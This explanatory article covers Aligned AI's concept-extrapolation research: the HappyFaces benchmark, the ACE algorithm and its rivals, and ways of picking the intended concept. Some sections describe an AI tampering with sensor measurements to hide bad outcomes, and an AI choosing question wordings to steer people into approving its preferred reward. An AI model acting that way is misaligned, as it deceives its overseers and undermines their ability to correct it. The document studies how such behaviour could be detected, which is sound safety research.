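Nobody seems to have published a HappyFaces score since the records were set, probably because researchers moved to other datasets, as the company's own team did.

The closest thing to a competition was a hackathon. A commenter on the company's post who wanted to organise one asked whether a single mix rate, such as 10%, would be enough instead of the full range. The answer was to hold two challenges, one at 50% and one at 10%. In January 2023 the French group EffiSciences opened a contest inspired by HappyFaces, which ran until mid-March and used only the easier rate, 50%.

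It also used different pictures. EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023) describes a dataset called human_age, which shows young and old faces with the word "young" or "old" printed on them. Contestants got 20,000 labelled pictures in which face and word matched, and about 70,000 unlabelled ones in which they matched half the time. The organisers scored one set of answers for accuracy on the unlabelled pictures, so a program that only read the word would get about 50%, not 75%. Contestants could submit several times, which let them try different interpretations. The organisers named the winners, with Franck Zibi in first place, but did not list scores beside the names. Those scores would not have been comparable with the HappyFaces figures anyway.

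EffiSciences ran DivDis as a baseline for the contest, and it got 97% on a practice dataset about hair colour but only 64% after training on part of human_age. The organisers describe hair colour as much simpler to classify than age. The 50% mix rate suited DivDis, so a shortage of conflicting examples cannot explain the poor result on age. The difficulty of recognising the second feature evidently matters a great deal too, so a HappyFaces score depends partly on how easily a network can recognise a smile. The score might be much lower for a subtler feature at the same mix rate.

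### Is it a test of unfamiliar situations?

One commenter doubted that HappyFaces tested concept extrapolation. Aligned AI's definition of the term sounded to this commenter like the established problem of handling inputs unlike the training data, but the benchmark looked more like clustering, in which a program sorts unlabelled items into groups by similarity.

The commenter described a simple solution of this kind. The program first sorts the unlabelled pictures into four clusters. Cluster A matches the labelled "happy" pictures, cluster B matches the labelled "sad" pictures, and clusters C and D hold the conflicting pictures. One classifier then labels A and C happy and B and D sad, while the other labels A and D happy and B and C sad. The program has then built an expression classifier and a text classifier without a concept of a smile.

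The commenter did not expect this recipe to win, since the first step ignores the labels, and suggested that a more specialised clustering method could use them. A low mix rate would also cause trouble. At 10%, clusters A and B might each hold 450 pictures out of 1,000, while C and D hold 50 each. A program set to find four groups could easily split the large clusters by hair colour or lighting and miss the small ones. The commenter concluded that if general clustering does badly, an AI will need more than two classifiers to be ready for every way its concepts might split.

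The objection is right that entrants' algorithms train on the conflicting pictures, so the combinations in the final test are no longer new to them. A deployed system would have to decide how to act on the early conflicting cases before it had collected a batch to learn from. But any method that learns from unlabelled examples which features can occur separately will have something in common with clustering, so clustering is not an accidental shortcut here.

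Another commenter pointed to Waterbirds, an existing dataset of land birds and water birds shown against land or water. The bird usually matches the background in Waterbirds, whereas the two features always match in the labelled part of HappyFaces. The commenter said that removing the exceptions from Waterbirds would give a test that was just as hard and more natural. The DivDis team made such a version, and Daniels and colleagues used it in 2025.

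More natural data is also less balanced. In the filtered Waterbirds set, one kind of conflicting picture makes up 40% of the unlabelled data and the other 10%. In a similar set of celebrity photographs, where the labelled pictures show only blond women and dark-haired men, the split is 49% to 1%. An algorithm that relies on the two kinds of conflict being equally common, as they are in the HappyFaces validation set, could do badly on these sets.

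### Cropping, and the company's reply

HappyFaces has a much simpler weakness. An entrant could cut each picture in two, then train one classifier on the upper part with the face and the other on the lower part with the word. When someone asked what would stop this, the answer was that the organisers would have to ask people not to do it, because cropping relies on a person's knowledge of what the two features are, which the algorithm is supposed to discover itself.

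A rule against this is difficult to write. EffiSciences banned labelling by hand and allowed only networks already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. A reader of its announcement asked about a hypothetical entrant who looked through such a network, picked out the parts that respond to faces and not to text, and trained a classifier on those. The entrant would not have labelled any pictures, but would still have told the program which feature to look for.

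The commenter who had raised clustering questioned whether such knowledge should count as cheating. It is cheating in a benchmark for general abilities. But a customer buying a safety product from a start-up would want it to contain as much knowledge of their field as possible, and supplying that knowledge is a normal part of safety engineering.

Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers who know their field. It said HappyFaces looks like a training exercise because machine-learning researchers are used to that format, but the company meant it as a toy model of a tool that monitors a system already in use and automatically detects and corrects unexpected model splintering. Engineers would train and monitor the main system using all their knowledge, and the tool would help them when features unexpectedly stopped correlating. The commenter called this a good way to frame it.

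The reply explains the ban on cropping, since engineers cannot build in knowledge of a split they never expected. It also explains the emphasis on low mix rates, because a monitor is more useful the sooner it detects a change. But HappyFaces tests only part of a monitor's job. Entrants know in advance that there are two features to find, while a real monitor would also have to detect whether a split had occurred. Most changes in a system's inputs, such as a new camera or different lighting, don't change what its labels mean. A monitor that produced a second interpretation after every such change would constantly interrupt its engineers with false alarms, which neither HappyFaces score penalises.

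## How does the ACE algorithm find several concepts in the same data?

ACE trains two classifiers to fit the same labelled examples but give opposite answers on a small share of the unlabelled ones. It picks the unlabelled examples on which the classifiers' predictions already come closest to disagreeing, then trains both classifiers as if opposite answers on those examples were correct. For pictures that combine a face and a word, the aim is for one classifier to learn to use the facial expression and the other to use the word.

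A reader of an early post by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman asked for technical details of Aligned AI's concept-extrapolation tool and was told they would be in a forthcoming paper. In 2023 Armstrong and colleagues called ACE proprietary and reported what it produced in CoinRun without giving the procedure. Daniels and colleagues, including Armstrong and Gorman, published the full method in September 2025 and noted that a patent was pending, as it had been in 2023.

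The published method is for classifiers that sort images or texts into two classes. Nobody has established whether it matches the version that the company used in CoinRun, so the 2025 experiments are evidence only about the published method. The 2023 paper describes a similar algorithm, which also uses unlabelled data to find several models that rely on different features. But Kahn describes a loop in which ACE forms two hypotheses, tests which one better accounts for the new data, and repeats this until one fits. The 2025 method contains no such test. Kahn may have simplified the algorithm, or the company may have changed it later.

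### Two heads on one network

Training two networks separately does not make them learn different rules, because simplicity bias pulls both towards the same easy feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* reports a test of this approach on its exception-free version of Waterbirds. Two independently trained networks reached a worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a classifier handles worst) of 34.8%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Using extra labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis, which forces its classifiers to differ, reached 82.4%.

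ACE also forces its classifiers to differ. It uses one shared network, which turns each picture into a list of numbers, and two small classifiers called heads, which take that list as input. Suppose class 1 is "happy" and class 0 is "sad". For a picture $x$, the first head outputs a probability $p_1(x)$ that the answer is "happy", and the second head outputs its own probability $p_2(x)$.

Both heads learn from the same labels. For each labelled picture, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

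$$L_{\text{lab}}=-\log P_1(y\mid x)-\log P_2(y\mid x)$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $P_j(y\mid x)$ is the probability that head $j$ gives it. The loss is small when both heads are confident and right. If training used nothing else, both heads would probably read the word, and neither would have any reason to change.

### One round of training

The unlabelled pictures provide that reason. Two heads can disagree in two ways. In the first pattern, head 1 answers "sad" and head 2 answers "happy", and in the second they answer the other way round. For every unlabelled picture, ACE calculates how probable each pattern is according to the heads:

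$$P^{(0,1)}(x)=\big(1-p_1(x)\big)\,p_2(x)\qquad\quad P^{(1,0)}(x)=p_1(x)\,\big(1-p_2(x)\big)$$

If head 1 gives a picture a 30% chance of being happy and head 2 gives it 60%, the first pattern (head 1 "not happy", head 2 "happy") has a probability of $0.7\times0.6=0.42$ and the second (the reverse) has a probability of $0.3\times0.4=0.12$. Both predictions are uncertain, but if the two labels differ, the first pattern is more likely.

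ACE then ranks the pictures by each probability and takes the top few for each pattern. How many it takes depends on a number that the user supplies, a lower bound $\bar r$ on the mix rate, which is the share of unlabelled pictures where the two concepts conflict. If the user expects both patterns to be equally common, the quota for each is

$$k=\left\lfloor \frac{N\bar r}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $N$ is the number of unlabelled pictures and the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 unlabelled pictures and a lower bound of 0.2, the user is assuming that at least 20 pictures conflict, and ACE takes 10 for each pattern.

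These 20 pictures now receive pseudo-labels, which are guesses that the training treats as answers. For the ten in the first pattern, the pseudo-label is "sad" for head 1 and "happy" for head 2. For the ten in the second, it is the reverse. Write $T^{(0,1)}$ and $T^{(1,0)}$ for the two groups. The loss on the unlabelled data is

$$L_{\text{unl}}=\frac1N\left[\sum_{x\in T^{(0,1)}}\!\!-\log\big(1-p_1(x)\big)-\log p_2(x)\;+\sum_{x\in T^{(1,0)}}\!\!-\log p_1(x)-\log\big(1-p_2(x)\big)\right]$$

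and training reduces the total, $L_{\text{lab}}+\lambda L_{\text{unl}}$, where $L_{\text{lab}}$ is now the average over the labelled pictures and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the disagreement matters. The picture in the example above contributes $-\log 0.7-\log 0.6\approx0.87$ to the sum. If training moves the heads to 10% and 90%, its contribution falls to 0.21. The other 80 pictures contribute nothing in this round, so the heads are free to agree or disagree about them.

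Small differences between the heads grow during training. If head 1 happens to rely slightly more on the word than head 2 does, smiling faces marked "SAD" will tend to rank near the top for the first pattern, and unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY" for the second. Training on the pseudo-labels then pushes head 1 to rely on the word and head 2 on the face, which widens the difference between them and makes the next ranking more accurate.

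An early mistake can grow just as easily. If the heads first differ over lighting, the top ten may consist of badly lit faces, and training will strengthen that difference instead. Daniels and colleagues note that earlier work on pseudo-labels had found this kind of instability. To counter it, they start the lower bound at zero and raise it by an equal step in each epoch (one pass through the training data). The heads learn only from labels at first, then train on a few of their most probable disagreements, and the quota gradually grows to its full size. Without this schedule, ACE with a lower bound of 0.5 did considerably worse on data with few conflicts. With a lower bound of 0.1, it did only slightly worse, presumably because the quota is always small.

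Separate quotas for the two patterns of disagreement rule out one false solution to HappyFaces, in which one head outputs "happy" if either sign is present and the other only if both are. Whenever these heads disagree, the first outputs "happy" and the second does not, so they cannot fill the quota for the opposite pattern.

Separate quotas cause trouble, however, when one pattern is rare. In a set of 1,000 unlabelled celebrity photographs, for example, 490 might conflict one way and only 10 the other, as in the dataset of blond women and dark-haired men. A lower bound of 0.1, split evenly, requires 50 photographs of each kind, so at least 40 of the pseudo-labels for the rare kind must be wrong. For uneven datasets, the researchers used a combined quota for both patterns, which worked better than separate quotas there but worse on even data. However, one pattern can fill a combined quota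 alone, so it no longer excludes the pair of heads that disagree in only one direction.

### Two earlier methods

DivDis has a similar structure, with two heads on a shared network, but its loss measures something else. It penalises mutual information, the amount that one head's answer reveals about the other's:

$$I=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P_1(a)\,P_2(b)}$$

Here $P(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled pictures on which head 1 answers $a$ and head 2 answers $b$, and $P_1(a)$ and $P_2(b)$ are the shares for each head alone. The result is zero when the two heads' answers are statistically independent.

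DivDis trains its heads to give statistically independent answers, rather than to disagree as much as possible, because a head that gives the opposite of the other's answer on every unlabelled picture still relies on the same feature. Independence rules this out, since each answer reveals the other. But it allows a head to answer "happy" to every unlabelled picture, because a constant answer is independent of everything. DivDis therefore has an optional second penalty that keeps each head's share of "happy" answers close to a share chosen in advance.

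D-BAT, the method of Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, does ask for disagreement on every unlabelled example. It trains one network in the ordinary way, then trains a second to fit the labels while minimising

$$-\log\Big[p_1(x)\big(1-p_2(x)\big)+\big(1-p_1(x)\big)p_2(x)\Big]$$

on each unlabelled picture. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks disagree. The team trained the networks one after the other because training them together proved unstable. Their reasoning was that when nobody knows the right answers in a new setting, a set of models should cover the possibilities as widely as it can, so that at least one of them is close to the truth.

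D-BAT worked very well in one test with handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in the labelled data, while the unlabelled and test pictures had random colours. An ordinary network learned the colours and identified 12.3% of the test digits, hardly better than the 10% expected from guessing. The better of the two D-BAT networks identified 90.2%.

But D-BAT has the same weakness as DivDis when conflicts are scarce, because it rewards a fixed amount of disagreement, which may not suit the data. For example, suppose 100 unlabelled faces have a mix rate of 20% and are evenly divided between smiles and frowns and between the two words. The correct expression and word classifiers agree on 80 pictures and conflict on 20. The table gives the penalty each method applies to this correct pair when both heads are completely confident.

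| Method | What it penalises on unlabelled data | Penalty for the correct pair | Mix rate at which this penalty is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, lower bound 0.2 | Failing to disagree on 10 pictures per pattern | 0 | 20% or more |
| DivDis | Any dependence between the answers | 0.19 | 50% |
| D-BAT | Any agreement | Infinite | 100% |

The three penalties are on different scales, so only their zeros are comparable. D-BAT's loss becomes infinite if the heads agree with complete confidence on even one picture. Real heads are never completely confident, but if each is 99% confident, the average penalty is still about 3.1, and nearly all of it comes from the 80 pictures on which the heads are right to agree.

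Independent researchers Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness before Aligned AI published ACE. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, they tested the two older methods, D-BAT and DivDis, on pictures that paired a handwritten digit with a car or a truck. D-BAT did best when digit and vehicle always conflicted in the unlabelled data, and DivDis did best when they conflicted half the time. At other mix rates, each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy.

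They also illustrated the failure with points on a square. One rule classifies points by horizontal position and the other by vertical position, and the first classifier has already learned the vertical rule. When the two rules disagree on every unlabelled point, D-BAT finds the horizontal rule exactly, but a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers in sequence draws a diagonal line. The diagonal rule fits all the labels and is independent of the first rule on the unlabelled points, but it mixes the two features.

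### What the proof establishes

Daniels and colleagues turned the comparison into a theorem about proper scoring rules. A loss is a proper scoring rule here if no pair of classifiers can get a lower loss than the correct pair. In symbols, let $q$ be the correct pair, $p$ any other, and $S(p,q)$ the loss of $p$ when $q$ is the truth. The condition is

$$S(q,q)\le S(p,q)\quad\text{for every } p$$

Without this property, a perfect search for the lowest loss can move away from the right answer even after finding it.

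For DivDis, the lowest possible penalty is zero, and the correct pair gets it only if the two concepts are independent in the unlabelled data. Let $q_1$ be the share of pictures that concept 1 places in class 1, and $q_2$ the share for concept 2. Independent concepts disagree at the rate

$$r^*=(1-q_1)\,q_2+q_1\,(1-q_2)$$

so DivDis is proper only when the mix rate is exactly $r^*$. Unbalanced concepts move this rate away from 50%, and in the celebrity photographs the condition holds at a mix rate of about 75%. D-BAT is proper only when the mix rate is 100%, since its penalty reaches zero only if the heads disagree about everything.

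ACE is proper whenever each quota is no larger than the true number of pictures with that pattern. If ten pictures belong to each pattern and the quota is ten, the correct pair ranks those ten first with a probability of one, and its unlabelled loss is zero, the lowest possible value. If the quota is 25, the loss also includes 15 pictures that don't belong, and the correct pair incurs a large loss for classifying them correctly. So the mix rate for ACE only has to fall within a range, whereas the older methods need a single value, and a user who underestimates the number of conflicts stays within that range.

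This is an advantage, but it does not guarantee that ACE finds the correct pair, because other pairs can get the same loss. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training, which uses only the labels, is also a proper scoring rule. In ordinary training, the correct pair gets the lowest loss because it fits every label, but two heads that both read the word get the same loss. ACE rules out that tie, because two identical heads cannot fill the quotas, but other ties remain. Suppose the unlabelled pictures come from a new camera that gives them a slight tint. One head reads the word, and the other reads the word but reverses its answer whenever it detects the tint. The two heads fit all the labels, since no labelled picture has a tint, and they disagree in both directions on the unlabelled pictures. They therefore get zero loss, although neither has learned anything about faces.

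Training may also fail to reach the lowest loss. It adjusts the network in small steps from a random start, and can end with a pair of heads that no small step would improve.

The proof treats the unlabelled data as one large set, but the image tests processed 64 unlabelled pictures at a time. With a lower bound of 0.1, the quota is three pictures per pattern in each batch. If the true mix rate is exactly 10% and the patterns are equally common, about 37% of random batches will contain fewer than three pictures of a given pattern. In those batches, some pseudo-labels will be wrong even though the lower bound is correct for the data as a whole. A cautious user would set the bound somewhat below the expected rate.

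### Choosing the lower bound

The first limitation the paper lists is ACE's sensitivity to this choice. Too high a bound forces errors, and too low a bound weakens the training signal, which the theorem doesn't show. With a true mix rate of 50% and a bound of 0.1, ACE uses pseudo-labels for only a tenth of the pictures and gets little guidance from the rest, so training is harder to steer toward the correct pair, even though that pair still has the lowest loss.

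A user sometimes knows roughly how often two features conflict. Otherwise, the researchers propose running ACE many times with different bounds and comparing the total loss on held-out data, labelled and unlabelled together. The loss should stay roughly level while the bound is below the true mix rate, because the data contain enough real conflicts for the heads to disagree on. Once the bound exceeds the true rate, the heads have to disagree about pictures on which the concepts agree, and the loss should rise. The user then picks the highest bound before the rise.

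In tests on four image datasets, this gave a very strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on real photographs. But someone has to decide how large a rise counts. The researchers chose their threshold after looking at the true mix rates and the test results, which a real user would not have, and they call it somewhat ad hoc. Nobody has yet shown that the threshold transfers to other data.

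The same held-out loss is useful for more routine decisions, such as when to stop training. Accuracy on labelled data can't guide these decisions if two features always occur together in that data. Researchers often tuned earlier methods with labels from the new setting, which the methods were meant to do without. For ACE, the total held-out loss tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. For DivDis and D-BAT, it did so only when the mix rate suited the method.

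### The 2025 tests

Daniels and colleagues ran their main comparison on six datasets in which two features always matched in the labelled data.

| Dataset | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Toy grid | Horizontal position of a point | Vertical position |
| FashionMNIST-MNIST | Top or bottom half of an outfit | Handwritten 0 or 1 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Car or truck | Handwritten 0 or 1 |
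| Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird | Land or water background |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Woman or man |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Whether negation words are present |

They tested mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and trained each method three times from different random starting points. They tested two versions of ACE, ACE 0.1 and ACE 0.5, named after their lower bounds. ACE 0.1 led at a mix rate of 10%, which agrees with the theorem.

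Other results suggest that a correct lower bound is neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy. On the three realistic datasets (Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI), ACE 0.5 had roughly the best worst-group accuracy at every mix rate. Its lower bound was false at 10% and 25%, so the theorem doesn't explain its accuracy there. The gradual schedule probably helped, since the heads could learn from real conflicts before the quota grew too large. ACE 0.1 became less accurate as the mix rate rose, although its bound was correct at every rate.

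The scores also depend on test labels, which a user would not have. After training, nothing marks which head classifies birds and which classifies backgrounds, so the researchers used the test labels to match heads to concepts before measuring each head's accuracy. This fairly tests whether ACE can produce both concepts, but it does not show that ACE can identify which one its designers meant.

### When the labelled data has exceptions

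The original Waterbirds data includes some exceptions, such as water birds on land, whose labels make the second head less likely to use the background rule. The researchers also tested the methods on this version. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
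| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

ACE 0.5 did best in every column, but its lead over DivDis on the worst group is only 3.2 points, and DivDis's results varied by more than that. The paper describes ACE's worst-group accuracy as substantially higher in the text but as comparable in the table caption, which is closer to the evidence. ACE's lead is much more convincing in the background column, where ACE 0.5 found the second concept with 90.7% accuracy, almost 18 points ahead of DivDis, even though the exceptions in the labelled data counted against it.

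ACE 0.1, the same algorithm with a different bound, barely beat ordinary training on the worst group. A user who had to guess which version to use could lose 17 points by choosing the wrong one.

The researchers also tried giving one head labels for the kind of bird and the other labels for the kind of background. ACE 0.5's worst-group accuracy rose to 75.6%, though with a wider spread, and D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%. They suspect that D-BAT improved because its first network learned a cleaner concept of the background, which gave the second network a clearer concept to differ from. This option is useful if the designers already know the two meanings, but concept extrapolation is meant for cases where they don't.

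### Disagreement about the wrong thing

The second limitation Daniels and colleagues acknowledge is that heads can learn to disagree over unrelated features while still fitting the labels, as in the example of the tinted pictures. Pagliardini and colleagues had reported the same problem with D-BAT. If it is easier to tell labelled data from unlabelled data than to learn a second useful feature, the second network can learn to detect which set a picture came from and change its answers accordingly.

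This problem is serious for Aligned AI's intended uses. In most of the test datasets, the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same source and differ only in how the features combine. A robot or a content filter in a new setting would encounter many other changes at once, and ACE has no way to identify which one matters. Daniels and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques that make a network represent old and new data in similar ways, which would make it harder for the heads to use differences such as a tint or a new camera, but they leave this to future work.

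Performance may also depend heavily on the network. Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best combination of architecture and earlier training with the second best could lower the score of DivDis or D-BAT by up to 20 points. With the labelled data held fixed, they could choose unlabelled data that made one type of network succeed and another do no better than guessing, and other data that reversed the result. Using more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement. They did not test ACE, which was still unpublished, but ACE depends in the same way on which features a network learns easily. ACE's 2025 image tests all used one architecture, ResNet50.

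### Detecting tampered measurements

The 2025 paper also includes an application closer to the concerns of AI safety, measurement tampering detection, which resembles the earlier example of an AI that interferes with carbon dioxide sensors. An AI acts, and several measurements indicate whether the outcome was good, but in some cases the AI may have tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. The measurements in the trusted data are known to be accurate. The task is to tell whether good measurements in the untrusted data are real or fake.

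Here the two concepts are "the outcome is good" and "the measurements indicate that the outcome is good". They always match in the trusted data but sometimes conflict in the untrusted data, where roughly 10% of cases are fakes. In these benchmarks the AI never tampers when the outcome is good, so the concepts can conflict in only one direction. ACE therefore needed only one quota, for cases in which the outcome head outputs "no" and the measurement head outputs "yes". This also makes it possible to tell the heads apart without test labels, since the outcome head is the one that outputs "no" when they disagree.

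The researchers used two existing benchmarks, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, with small language models of 350 million and one billion parameters. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Over eight runs, ACE 0.1 did better than both baseline methods and DivDis. It did not score highest on either benchmark, though it came within a percentage point of the best method on Diamond in a Vault.

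The best-performing method, probing for evidence of tampering, averaged 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. It trains a detector on untrusted cases in which the measurements contradict one another, as happens when an AI tampers with some sensors and misses others. ACE does not use the untrusted measurements. That made the task harder, but it could be an advantage against an AI that can tamper with every sensor, because the other method would then have no contradictions to learn from. The benchmarks did not test this. The winning method also scored higher than the 0.95 and 0.86 reported in the paper that introduced the benchmarks. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in how training began explain the gap, and they warn against comparing figures between the two papers.

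The untrusted cases in these benchmarks are generally harder than the trusted ones, whether or not anyone has tampered with the measurements. The heads could therefore come to disagree about a case merely because it is difficult. ACE still did well, which is some evidence that it can handle an irrelevant change, at least when it has to find only one kind of conflict and its lower bound is close to the true rate.

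## How is the intended concept chosen from the candidates?

ACE might produce one classifier that sorts HappyFaces pictures by expression and another that sorts them by the written word, but nothing in the classifiers shows which the designers wanted. Aligned AI has proposed asking a person to choose, having the AI act in a way that suits both candidates, and eventually letting the AI choose.

### Asking about a disputed picture

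The simplest method is to find a picture on which the classifiers disagree, such as a smiling face marked "SAD", and ask a person for the correct label. That one label shows which classifier they wanted, because "happy" fits a program that reads expressions and "sad" fits one that reads text.

Other programs also request help with unfamiliar pictures, but they use each reply only as the label of a single picture. Aligned AI argues that its version uses the person's time better because the reply also gives information about the algorithm's "true loss function", the goal its training should have had. If the face and the word conflict in 100 new pictures, choosing between two finished classifiers determines how all 100 are classified, whereas labelling one picture may barely change how the program classifies the other 99.

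Real classifiers make mistakes, so a single reply can mislead. The best HappyFaces result implies that the classifiers got about 85% of the conflicting pictures right. If their mistakes are independent, a small share of their disagreements will be pictures that both of them got wrong, and there the reply selects the wrong classifier. That share is

$$\frac{0.15^2}{0.15^2+0.85^2}\approx 0.03$$

Taking the majority of three replies cuts the risk from about 3% to about 0.3%.

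For CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues proposed a slightly different question, in which the agent shows a person two images and the person picks the one that shows the right behaviour. Each image shows a situation that a different candidate reward function scores highly. The researchers describe the person's choice as a single bit of information.

A reply about a disputed picture is a label, so this method is close to choosing with a small labelled set, as DivDis does. DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much its heads' predictions differ, gets labels for the most disputed ones, and keeps the head with the highest accuracy on them. The default is 16 labels for two heads, though *Diversify and Disambiguate* reports that one was sometimes enough. On data with complete spurious correlations, DivDis with four labels from the new setting beat two methods that used 128 such labels to retrain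 a network.

Labelling random pictures is less efficient. At a mix rate of 10%, there is an 18% chance that 16 random pictures include no conflicting ones, and then the labels don't help choose between the heads. But people can label random pictures in advance, and those labels can also reveal cases where both heads agree but are wrong, which a search for disagreements would miss.

### What a reply can miss

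A person who picks a candidate from an image may misread what the candidate responds to. Someone who sees the CoinRun agent beside a coin will probably assume that the candidate rewards getting coins, but the image would look the same if it rewarded touching anything yellow. This worry is realistic because the maze agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

As a partial remedy, the DivDis team suggests using software that highlights the parts of a picture each head relies on. A person could then see that one head uses the mouth and the other the lettering, without labelling any new pictures. This works when the features are in different places, but highlighting a coin would not show whether its colour or its shape mattered.

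Pictures are also an easy case. A reader of one of Armstrong's posts pointed out that when two abstract concepts separate inside a very capable AI, there may be nothing to show a person. The AI could work out how to explain the choice, but only if it was already motivated to learn what the person wanted. Asking the person would then no longer be an independent safeguard on that motivation.

The intended concept may also be neither of the candidates. A person who has to choose between two images will choose one, and the AI will take that as confirmation. Asking the person to label several disputed pictures can reveal this error. On each picture, exactly one of the two heads agrees with the person. If the person agrees with one head nine times and the other seven times, neither head has learned what the person meant. If all 16 labels match the same head, coincidence is very unlikely, since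 an unrelated concept that matched each head half the time would produce that result only about once in 33,000 attempts. With four labels, it would happen once in eight.

Finding out that both candidates are wrong doesn't produce a better one. Generating more candidates may not solve this, since Benoit and colleagues found that extra classifiers did not fix the weaknesses of DivDis and D-BAT.

More candidates also require more questions. A yes-or-no reply can at best halve the list, so 100 candidates need at least seven replies, and could need 99 if each reply eliminates only one. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong suggests that the AI concentrate on candidates that fit the training data well but are hard to satisfy together. This would avoid many questions, because the AI doesn't need to choose between two rewards that lead it to do the same thing. The questions would never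 stop entirely, though, since new situations keep separating features that used to occur together.

Armstrong's essay also describes how asking could fail as an AI becomes more capable. If the AI can predict which reward function people's answers will support under each wording of a question, it can effectively choose its own reward by choosing the wording, and get people to approve it. For example, the AI chief executive with its teddies could ask shareholders either whether they would like a loyal companion or whether the company should sell cloned human brain tissue.

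His remedy is to give the AI example questions that people have marked as manipulative or honest, and have it ask questions that resemble the honest ones. It could also propose new questions for people to mark. But he expects this to fail eventually too, once the AI can get whichever answer it likes using only questions that count as honest. Then it would have to extrapolate by its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution built in. He mentioned to AXRP that one replacement for human feedback could be an idealised form of it, which the AI would also have to extrapolate.

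### The prudent average

An AI can also act without finding out which candidate is right. Armstrong and colleagues define a prudent agent as one that maximises the average of the candidate reward functions. For two candidates, that is

$$\bar R=\tfrac12\,(R_0+R_1)$$

In CoinRun, let $R_0$ be 1 if the agent reaches the right-hand end and $R_1$ be 1 if it gets the coin, and let each be 0 otherwise. The table also gives the lower of the two rewards, a stricter way to combine them.

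| What the agent achieves | $R_0$ (end) | $R_1$ (coin) | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The end only | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| The coin only | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average works well when the agent can easily collect the coin and reach the end. An agent that pursued only $R_0$ would run past the coin, but the prudent agent collects it for an extra half point. The prudent agent wastes some effort on reaching the end, but the designers still get what they wanted.

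This changes when getting the coin is dangerous. Suppose the agent is certain to reach the end if it goes straight there. If it detours for the coin, it gets the coin and then reaches the end with probability $s$; otherwise, a monster kills it before it reaches either. The direct route yields a reward of ½ and the detour yields $s$ on average, so the prudent agent makes the detour only if its chance of survival is above 50%. If the coin were established as the goal, the agent would make the detour at any odds. This may partly explain why the prudent agent got the coin less often than the agent that received a person's answer.

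The average does not protect against pursuing the wrong goal when reaching one goal rules out the other. Each goal then gives a reward of ½, so the agent has no reason to prefer the coin. If it would get the coin with probability $p$ or reach the end with probability $q$, its expected rewards are $p/2$ and $q/2$, so it pursues whichever goal is easier, which may well be one that nobody intended.

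A longer list of candidates can make this worse. Suppose one candidate is getting the coin and the other three are versions of going right (touching the wall, covering distance and reaching the last platform). If the agent must choose between the coin and the end, its reward is 1/4 for the coin and 3/4 for the end. It chooses the end because the list contains several near-copies of the wrong goal.

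Averages also depend on the scale of each reward. Take the AI that cannot tell whether to produce happy people or videos of them. Suppose a unit of resources makes one person happy or produces 1,000 videos, and each candidate counts its own product. If the AI spends a share $x$ on videos, the average is

$$\tfrac12\big[1000x+(1-x)\big]$$

which is highest when $x=1$, so it makes only videos. Armstrong suggested to AXRP that an AI could add the logarithms of the rewards instead:

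$$\log(1000x)+\log(1-x)$$

This is highest when $x=\tfrac12$. The factor of 1,000 adds only a constant, so it no longer affects the choice. Half the resources still go to pointless videos, but the other half make people happy.

Armstrong expects such mixtures to be tolerable because most human values have diminishing returns. People have no agreed exchange rate between the Mona Lisa and human lives, but most of the rates they might settle on lead to a world with both art and people. Even a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, combines fairly well with human flourishing, since an AI can provide some of each. But directly opposed goals have no acceptable compromise, and Armstrong's example is a candidate that values extreme suffering and one that values happiness. He called conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method".

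In his essay on reward splintering, he suggested starting with something more cautious than an average, such as a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest of the rewards but changes gradually. If the agent used the lower reward in the table, it would make the dangerous detour at any odds, because reaching the end alone scores zero. But this rule gives the agent no reason to act when it can achieve only one goal, and a single absurd candidate that nothing satisfies could rule out every plan.

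Stopping may sometimes be the right response. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, an essay that builds on Armstrong's work, compares the AI to a human assistant who is torn about what to do. The assistant should do only what seems clearly good in all respects, or preferably stop and ask. An agent that maximises the average of the candidate rewards won't stop, because satisfying one of two candidates still earns it half a point. An AI could use Armstrong's measure of splintering to check whether the candidates conflict, then average them if they are compatible and wait for a person if they aren't.

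Classifiers can do this more easily than agents. Daniels and colleagues suggest keeping all of ACE's classifiers and using them together to estimate uncertainty. A hospital could accept the result when its collapsed-lung and chest-drain detectors agree, and send the other X-rays to a doctor. This is useful if the doctor has time to review them, but a robot mid-task may not be able to wait for a person's answer.

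### Can the AI choose for itself?

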